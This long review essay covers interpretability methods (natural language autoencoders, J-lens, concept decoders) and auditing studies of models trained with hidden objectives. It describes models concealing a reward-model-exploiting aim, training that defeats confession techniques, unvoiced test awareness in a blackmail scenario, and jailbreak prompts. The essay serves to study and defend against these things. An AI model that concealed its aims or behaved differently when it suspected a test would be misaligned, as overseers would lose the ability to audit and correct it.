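The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into an activation, so researchers can test a description by changing it. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually finished with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned rabbits repeatedly. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break.

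With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

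Another experiment is harder to explain as merely making a particular word more likely, as the "mouse" edit may have done. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a system prompt (a set of background instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's text did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. Because the edit concerned the reward and not the answer, it seems to have reached something earlier in the model's reasoning. However, the behaviour varied with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

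### Suspicions that the model did not voice

NLAs have also produced evidence that models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. One of Anthropic's tests examines whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and gave no sign of suspicion, but the NLA's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

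To measure this more widely, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to a test. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

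Because nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect that belief. The NLA measure rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several differences were within noise. The measure can still miss a good deal. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled out of several thousand often missed the relevant passage.

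The verbalizer also produces false statements. When the subject model processed a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA's description named a source that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training while FVE kept rising, even though deleting a true statement from a description damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

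### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that we should expect this, because the method rewards descriptions for something other than being true. They distinguish sufficient descriptions, which contain enough information to recover the activation, from faithful ones, which describe the role the activation actually plays.

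A description might include two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. An inspector cares about the second claim, but the first may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right place in activation space. If so, deleting the second claim would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording shifted the vector.

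They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers had evidence that the model used an internal feature for Texas to reach the answer, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the model would probably have answered something else. An NLA's training measures only the distance between two vectors, so a description never has to predict anything.

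Šekrst and Geld are right about the score. The loss contains no term for truth, and the evidence that true statements help reconstruction concerns only statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence does not extend to statements about the model's thinking. They also treat NLA texts as hypotheses to check by other means, so the dispute is mostly about how much those checks can establish.

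Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit in the reward experiment changed the model's behaviour but doubt that it uncovered a belief. The added vector may have carried the content of the edit, so the model responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards some output. Similarly, evaluation awareness might be a reaction to artificial-looking prompts, since the tests with steering and more realistic prompts would have given the same results in that case.

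Even on this weaker reading, the researchers could use the English description to predict which way the behaviour would move, which a false description would have allowed only by luck. That is good evidence that the word "reward" referred to something the model was using, but an inspector could not tell from it which goal the model has. A model that gives even numbers because it is following what it takes to be instructions would respond the same way in this experiment as one that wants to score well, but the two could behave very differently when the instructions and the score conflict.

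The practical part of the objection is more worrying, because researchers have no known answer to check against when a released model has a hidden aim. When the model's behaviour is ordinary, they can check a description by intervening or by looking through the training data. Šekrst and Geld suggest using the reconstructor to make checks easier. An auditor would edit one clause about the state's purpose. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score never supported that clause, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model does what the clause implies. Šekrst and Geld also want identifying and explanatory statements kept in separate fields, and the rate of false statements published as a minimum estimate of error. These proposals seem sensible, but the check still requires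 someone to predict what behaviour a given purpose would produce.

### More training and worse answers

Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on questions closer to the ones an auditor would ask. The evaluation isn't independent, because Mossing also worked on the original NLAs, but some of the results are unfavorable to the method. All the results are for Qwen3-8B.

One group of tests examined whether an NLA could reveal information that a model had picked up but could not report. The researchers gave Qwen blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. Then they gave Qwen the NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations at a few points in each text, without the text itself. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. A much stronger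 model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better from the text alone than Qwen did from the descriptions, so the information was in the text, and translating Qwen's activations into English helped Qwen use it.

Another test checked whether the NLA's text revealed why Qwen made a mistake. Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a mark beside one option. The mark was beside the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. Sometimes Qwen followed the mark, and sometimes it would have made the same mistake without it. The researchers determined which by removing the mark and asking again. An AI judge then used the NLA's text to try to distinguish the two cases. Its scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training, then levelled off despite more training and better designs. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model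 would have done in other circumstances. That would matter a great deal for reading goals, because a goal is supposed to predict choices in new situations.

Reconstruction can improve while descriptions become less useful. The clearest evidence comes from scores tracked over 500 rounds of training. Every score improved sharply at first, but the NLAs then became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the method Qwen had used on a maths problem, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing attribute this to the limited space in a description, which leads training to drop facts that do little for reconstruction, including ones an auditor would want.

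The researchers also tried to reduce false statements by having an AI judge reward true ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. Adding it for only the last 50 rounds worked better. Accuracy rose substantially and vagueness increased only slightly, although the descriptions then picked up fewer of the concepts that the researchers had injected into the model.

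Another worry is that an NLA may only rewrite the text the model is reading. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a good test of this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, one per secret word (moon, ship or snow), to hint at the word without saying it. They then applied NLA verbalizers trained on the original models. When the prompt contained none of the words, the descriptions still named the copy's own secret at 12 to 25% of token positions and another copy's secret at no more than 2.8%. All three copies of a model received the same input, so the difference must have come from the activations. Most positions were uninformative, however, so an auditor who read only a few at random could easily miss the secret.

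### What may not go into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an activation may hold information in a form that a model cannot express in language. For example, a model with a backdoor, which is a trained response to a secret trigger, may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other techniques can detect it. They are unsure whether an NLA would find safety-relevant information in this form, but this has not seemed to be an obstacle in their audits so far.

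Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, approach the question from the other side and look for the representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the J-lens, starts by estimating how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would, on average, change the model's final-layer activations at that position and later ones. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write this as an average of derivatives,

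J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for positions t′ at or after t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and passing the result through the model's normal output step ranks every token in the vocabulary, with the tokens the model is poised to say at the top. Gurnee and colleagues call the corresponding representations the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of derivatives like J_ℓ. They compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which only a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists associated with that theory, places the J-space within a band of intermediate layers.

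According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space carries the steps of silent reasoning. Once "France" is active there, the model can then recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. When the researchers kept Claude from using it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

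The J-space patterns are also smaller in magnitude than other representations. According to a second-hand figure in an explainer from the company Apolo, they account for a few percent of the variance in activations. If that is about right, a description could reach an FVE of 0.8 and miss the J-space entirely. NLAs do pick up rhyme plans and suspicions, so they don't miss all of it, but missing it would barely lower the score.

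This partly helps an inspector looking for goals, because a plan that takes several steps of deliberate reasoning would probably have to pass through the J-space, the part of the model's internal state that it can most easily put into words, but a habitual tendency would not have to. Another system might still be able to describe what lies outside the J-space, since the J-lens finds only what the model is ready to put into words.

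The J-lens also reads out one token at a time, which is a problem for concepts that take more than one. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a model had to complete a sentence with "event horizon", and the J-lens found "black" where the model was presumably representing a black hole. Their method uses such fragments to generate candidate phrases, then works out an internal representation for each phrase and compares it with the activation. Across five models, the complete method ranked the right concept among the top ten for 23 to 62% of prompts. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, that rose to 80 to 99%. So the main difficulty was generating the right phrase, since the activations usually matched the concept once it was named. The method could not identify an alien concept that has no name, because there would be no phrase to compare with the activation.

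### A learned list of concepts instead of English

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, leave English out of the middle. Huang and colleagues work at the research lab Transluce, and their system also has two parts with a narrow channel between them. An encoder reads an activation a from the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and passes on

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b).

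W_enc contains 32,768 learned directions, b is a learned adjustment, and TopK keeps the 16 directions that score highest for each token and sets the rest to zero. W_emb turns those 16 entries back into a form that a language model can take as input. A decoder, which is a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra trainable weights, has to answer a question in English using a′. Because the encoder never receives the question and the decoder has no other access to the original activation, the encoder has to pass on concepts that are useful for many questions.

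The encoder and decoder first train on ordinary web text. The subject model reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses its activations for the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user. The system is scored on predicting text and answering these questions, not on rebuilding activations as an NLA is, and this difference bears on Šekrst and Geld's complaint. The system could still succeed by relying on something that merely correlates with the right answer.

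As with a sparse autoencoder, nobody chooses the concepts in advance. A separate automated system labels them afterwards for people to read, and the decoder doesn't use the labels. Sometimes a label explains little about how the decoder uses a concept. For example, when the subject model inferred that its user was a man, two of the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

The concept list can help with answers that are hard to verify. Huang and colleagues asked the subject model for instructions for harmful acts such as building a bomb. It refused, usually citing the user's safety. When asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because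 the labels came from a different process. But the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active in many harmless conversations.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much the narrow channel limits the decoder. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving instructions it would normally refuse to give, and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. When the prompts disguised the request as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful content 50% of the time with 16 concepts per token, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. For a more complicated jailbreak that hid the request in a word game, giving the decoder the full activations instead of the narrow channel more than tripled its success rate. Huang and colleagues note that the decoder had never trained on inputs of that kind.

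*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post linked to the paper and written by one of its coauthors, argues that sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve a technical problem about how networks store information. It proposes training an assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure. Its designers would make what it learns available to people by building in a narrow channel, as in the paper, or by making explainability part of the training objective. Huang and colleagues similarly say that their concepts are legible to the decoder, which they treat as a very rough stand-in for a human reader. If a person took the decoder's place during training, the concepts would have to suit that person.

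The system is relevant to the claim that a finding must use concepts people already have, because its decoder works with a vocabulary that nobody chose, and human words appear only in the questions, answers and labels. Its results on compression are less clear. The decoder sometimes did better with the full activations than with the short list. But on jailbreaks, a decoder trained with the list did better than a similar one that had always read the full activations, even when the first decoder no longer had to use the list.

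## Finding a planted objective in a language model

Researchers can check an NLA's description of a rhyme against the rhyme the model goes on to write. They have nothing similar to check a description of a goal against, unless they gave the model the goal themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, then had people who didn't know the goal look for it.

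### The invented study

The planted objective concerns reward models. Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers as human raters would, and then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. A reward model can have biases, meaning preferences that the raters don't share, and a chat model can learn to exploit them.

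Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model that Marks's team built, describe it as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages. In the first, the researchers trained it on documents about a fictional academic paper attributed to a research group at Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others are not, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

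The other five preferences help to show whether the model has a goal or only 47 habits. A model that had only learned habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would have no reason to act on a preference that training never rewarded. A model with the goal of pleasing reward models would have a reason to, because it has read that they have these five preferences too.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, and ran this test. They left five biases out of the second stage, then wrote 100 prompts for each one where it would apply. Their main method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. This made the model exploit both the trained biases and the five untrained ones more often. A version trained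 only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised worse. Two models can therefore learn many of the same habits even if only one has much of an aim behind them.

The aim also gives the model a reason to hide it. One of the invented biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that training flaws may affect a model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues reinforced the concealment by having Claude devise conversations meant to extract a confession, then training their model to prefer replies that hid the aim. Before this training, when a user asked why it gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds, the model blamed biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. Afterwards, it said it found odds helpful. It almost never confessed after the training, even when the questioner already knew the aim.

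### Documents, confessions and an unnamed feature

Four human teams investigated the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in this earlier work relied crucially on access to the training data. The data included the documents about the invented study, which explain the model's beliefs about reward models in plain English, so an auditor who finds them has little need to look inside the network.

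In later runs, the success of AI auditors depended heavily on where they searched. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their auditors only the data from the first stage, the auditors searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost immediately. Auditors with the data from every stage did worse. They seemed to assume that a misbehaving model must have gone wrong late in training, so they mostly searched the data from the later stages.

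The interpretability work in the original audit also depended on the documents, though less obviously. It used a sparse autoencoder, which could learn a dictionary entry for biases in reward models only because its training data included the documents. A label on such an entry is still evidence about the network.

The model's own words were another source of evidence. Concealment training mostly shapes what a model writes in its role as assistant, so Marks's team tried putting it in other roles. In one technique, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In the other, it continues a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. The passage breaks off just as the writer is about to explain why. The first technique revealed something about reward-model bias in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%, which is high enough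 to be useful to an auditor who draws many samples. In the replication, however, both techniques worked before the concealment training and essentially failed after it, so an auditor can't count on them to work on a model trained to conceal its objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues then searched their model for a signal with a general-purpose sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented study. They summed each feature's activation at the token that marks the start of the model's reply, across many prompts, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of them, feature 30277, was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. All these behaviours have in common is that the invented study lists them. The feature was also active on mentions of the Oxford study in the training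 documents.

An inspector who looked up this feature's usual meaning would have been misled. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning. The planted model seems to use an existing feature for a new purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues could see what the feature's examples had in common because they already had the list of biases. They didn't run an auditing game, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team that lacked the list.

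An auditor could have used the feature without understanding it, by noting which answers activated it and examining those more closely. This would be evidence that several odd habits shared a cause, but it would not identify the cause. A small follow-up posted by an individual on the LessWrong forum, *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession*, reports that 43 features in the replicated model distinguish replies that conceal from replies that confess. Some of these features came from the training, while others were existing language patterns that the training amplified, so even a reliable signal of this kind may not be a trace of the planted objective.

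### AI auditors and the unifying aim

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, 2025) introduced an AI investigator that can talk to a model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, and tested it on the same planted model. It solved the game 13% of the time under standard settings. It could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted model's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study.

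This makes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a sparse autoencoder may be working as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. They also worry that it may miss any concept that is rare in its training data, or that the subject model has pieced together from many documents even though no single document contains it.

They designed their own test with these worries in mind. They trained a sparse autoencoder and an NLA on generic text only, at the same layer of the model with the planted objective. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original paper. It could question the model and, depending on the run, use the sparse autoencoder, the NLA or a search of the training data. It then had to submit a report naming the root cause of the misbehaviour and as many resulting behaviours as it could find.

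Auditors with the NLA found the root cause without access to training data. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to show one of its quirks, such as chocolate in a recipe, and ran the NLA over the response. Some of the descriptions called the behaviour a case of known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help under any combination of tools. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

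A list of accurate features can therefore leave out the goal. The auditor with the autoencoder had accurate findings about the model's behavior, but each could have had a separate cause. The NLA supplied a short statement that covered them all. Limited human memory can't explain why the auditor needed this summary in this case, since the auditor was itself a machine and still did not infer the goal from the separate biases. A stronger auditor than Sonnet 4.6 might have done so.

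### Which layer, and whose knowledge

The researchers trained the NLA in this test on a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, as in their main Claude experiments, produced descriptions that often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. One possible explanation is that the model computes the reason for doing something before it computes what to write, and that the later layers no longer need the reason.

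This is a serious problem for anyone auditing a model whose aim is unknown. If the researchers had followed their usual practice, they would have read about chocolate and missed the motive. They knew where to look because someone had already found the motive. An auditor could train NLAs at many layers, but each one takes a lot of compute. For an open model with 27 billion weights, one round of reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

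There is also some doubt about where the NLA's words come from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford study, although its own training text never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this and interpret their result as NLA training drawing out knowledge that the planted model already had. On that interpretation, some of the evidence is close to a confession, because a copy of the model, retrained to describe activations instead of answering as an assistant, reveals what the original learned to hide.

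The layer result suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The later NLA was applied to the same planted model, but its output didn't mention reward models, so the copy doesn't bring up the Oxford study for every activation it is given. The activation must contribute something, although nobody has separated the two contributions for this model. A fairly direct test would be to apply an NLA built from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which wasn't trained on the documents, to the planted model.

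Building a reader from the model it will examine can also backfire. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Oracles trained on activations from a model that had learned to conceal a particular word became worse at reporting that word, as if they had learned to conceal it too. When such an oracle doesn't report a concept, an auditor can't tell whether the subject model lacks the concept or the oracle has learned to leave it out.

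### Comparing a model before and after training

If the inspector also has the model as it was before the suspicious training, a natural step is to subtract. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, feed the same text to both versions and compute

Δ = h_after − h_before

at one position in the text, then ask an NLA to describe Δ. They use NLAs trained on the original models, so the reader has never met the planted secret. This removes the doubt about a confessing copy.

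These NLAs had not been trained on differences between activations, so the researchers first tested whether they could describe the result of adding and subtracting activations. They used word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". When they combined the activations for three words this way, 80 to 87% of the NLAs' descriptions at the most informative position named the fourth word. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

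The next test used more models that hint at a secret word, 20 for each of four open models. For most of them, some description of Δ contained the secret, although the prompts were neutral and unrelated to it. The best positions for finding it came before the user's message, where the text is the same in every conversation, so the trait was visible before anybody had asked the model anything. A few of the successes are weak evidence, because the NLAs mentioned "book" for nearly every model, including those with a different secret.

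A secret word is a long way from a goal. Three further models come closer. Their developers trained them on a narrow kind of bad advice, and models with such training tend to misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An AI judge graded how well each method uncovered what the training had done, from 1 to 5:

| Trained on | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
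|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The activation difference lens interprets Δ partly by converting it into likely words and partly by steering the model along Δ to see what the model writes. The "questions only" column shows results for an AI that could send the models up to five prompts but saw nothing internal. All three internal methods beat it on average, and the NLA did worst of the three.

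The NLA's low score seems to come partly from how its descriptions are written. They usually open with a remark about genre and format, such as the tone of a blog article, and only some mention the subject of the bad advice, in passing. The judge took the repeated remarks about format to be the main finding and overlooked the subject even where it was mentioned.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried training the NLA further, with a bonus whenever it named the secret. On models not used in this training, one NLA went from naming the secret in 9.2% of descriptions to 35.8%, and another only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus requires someone to know the right word in advance, so it can't help find an aim that nobody has named. The approach also requires the earlier version of the model, which developers have but an outside inspector or another company's AI often won't.

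### Better reading that didn't help the auditor

The NLA result on the planted model is encouraging, but other tests of similar tools have been much less so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current mechanistic tools don't give AI investigators clear gains. It relies on *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tests ordinary behaviours rather than planted ones. In that study, an AI predictor forecasts how a model will behave in experiments, and the study scores each tool that reads the model's internals by how much it improves the forecasts. The survey names activation oracles among the tools that brought no clear improvement. All four researchers behind the study had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

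The two findings are compatible. Marks's model has an objective that an auditor would struggle to guess from its answers, so a tool that detects hidden ideas can contribute a lot. But a capable predictor may already forecast ordinary behaviour about as well as it can from the text alone. Karvonen and colleagues caution that researchers plant behaviours with narrow training, that results can vary a good deal with how the planting is done, and that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

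*Pando* (2026) tests part of this explanation. It varies whether a model explains its decisions honestly, misleadingly or not at all, and it gives auditors with and without internal access the same transcript and the same number of questions. Without these controls, a tool can look useful only because it prompted the auditor to ask better questions. When the explanations are honest, asking the model works at least as well as every internal method. When they are missing or misleading, some internal methods help, notably those that trace which parts of the input drive a decision.

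*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 more planted models and an AI auditor that can use different tools, so researchers can measure how much a tool that inspects internals adds compared with one that only changes how the auditor prompts the model. The benefit can depend on what the researchers planted. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models for medical settings. All three internal tools helped the auditor find a bias about race, but one of them, steering, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction, lowered recovery of a bias about age by 0.21. How often a model mentioned its bias in its own words correlated strongly (0.79) with how well an auditor did by questioning alone. A high success rate on a planted model may therefore depend more on how readily the researchers made the model mention its bias than on the tools.

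### An aim that began as English

All of these planted aims favour translation because the researchers chose aims that could already be expressed in human concepts. Marks's model learned about reward models from English documents, so a name for its aim, an explanation of it and 52 examples existed before the model had the aim. A secret word is an even more extreme case. AlphaZero's plans, by contrast, came from self-play, and people had to work out afterwards whether human concepts could express them.

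Success on such a test is therefore weak evidence that people could read an aim that training produced without anyone writing it down. Failure is more informative. The generic sparse autoencoder and the NLA at the later layer both failed to reveal an aim that was easy to state in English, and there is little reason to expect them to do better with one that is hard to state. The models trained on bad advice are a slightly fairer test, since the training examples did not spell out their broader misbehaviour, but the advice was still about an ordinary human topic.

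The grading also favours findings stated in English. Sonnet had to submit a written report, which Claude Opus 4.6 marked against a rubric. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the earlier work's rubric gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause for it, and two of them marked 22 reports by hand to calibrate the grader. Sonnet still had to put the evidence into words, so an auditor that had found something like feature 30277 and could tell exactly when the hidden aim was active, but not what it was, would have failed.

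Also, a report succeeds under the rubric if it establishes that the model knows about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, which is slightly different from having an aim. A model could know that chocolate exploits a bias and still add it out of trained habit. The evidence that a model with a planted objective is pursuing an aim comes from its behaviour on the biases left out of training, and the auditors didn't have to predict that behaviour.

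The NLA helped auditors name the root cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of quirks they found. Knowing that the model does whatever it thinks reward models like helps an auditor predict its behavior only if the auditor also knows what the model thinks they like, and that list was in the invented study.

An inspector that only needs to act on what it finds could instead be tested on how well it predicts which of two answers the model will give in situations where the aim matters, including ones that training left out. It would not have to explain its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues tested their predictor in roughly this way, but on ordinary behaviour, and the internal tools brought no clear gain. None of these studies ran such a test for a hidden aim.

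## Signals that networks can read and people cannot

The aims in the auditing experiments all began as English descriptions, but networks also use patterns that people don't notice even when looking straight at them. The best-known examples come from image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "cat". Researchers have known for over a decade that changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice can make an accurate classifier put it in the wrong class. Many used to regard these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, as flukes of the training data or of the mathematics of very large inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these pictures can exploit patterns that really do predict what a picture shows.

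### Photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

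average of min_δ [y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. It predicts the class of ordinary pictures, but tiny changes to a picture can make it predict the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a classifier for using such features.

To test whether classifiers rely on these signals, the researchers chose a new class for each training photograph, adjusted its pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, because a picture that plainly shows a dog may be labelled a cat. The researchers then trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

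| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The 43.7% from the fixed rule is better evidence than the 63.3% from random classes, even though it is lower. The fixed rule might label every dog as a cat, and a classifier that learned only what people can see would then call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. With random classes, a small part of the accuracy could come from visible features that leaked into the new labels.

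Other networks learned the patterns too. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five other designs on the fixed-rule photographs. The designs that learned most from the photographs were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network, which suggests that they used patterns similar to the ones it used.

This supports the premise that a network can use features for which people have no concepts. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on these features, nobody should expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Methods that adjust an explanation until it looks sensible may hide what the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues propose changing the training so that models learn features closer to human ones.

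### Real patterns or artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether these features are real in any interesting sense. They point out that a meaningless mark stamped on every dog picture would also help a classifier find dogs, and propose that a truly useful feature should help under several ways of learning. To test this, they built datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on them in four ways: using labels, matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise.

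For each way of learning, Li and colleagues divided the accuracy reached with the features by the accuracy reached with the original pictures, and reported the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet it was 0.672 and 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning. Some loss was to be expected, because they had extracted the features from networks trained with labels, but they extracted the robust features in the same way and those lost far less.

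I don't think this overturns the earlier result. The 2019 classifiers sorted ordinary, unaltered photographs, so the patterns were present and did predict the class. Li and colleagues show that such patterns are much less useful for other purposes, which may be why people never formed concepts of them.

Some of the patterns may also be less foreign than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people do see, such as a cat's whiskers. Some adversarial examples may involve no feature at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases.

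Part of the disagreement is philosophical and depends on what it takes for a network to represent something. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a test from Freiesleben. Part of a network represents a human concept if it becomes active when the input contains an instance of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Suppose a part responds to the invisible pattern that goes with dogs, and the network is shown a cat picture altered to carry that pattern. The part has responded wrongly if the standard is the human concept of a dog, but correctly if the standard is a concept defined by the pattern, which could be called dog_M in the notation of Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim. Freiesleben's test starts from a human concept, so it cannot settle which of the two concepts the network should have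 been using.

### A preference sent through lists of numbers

Any network trained on similar pictures can pick up the patterns in photographs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model with a preference for some animal could pass the preference to another model through lists of numbers, but this seemed to work only between closely related models.

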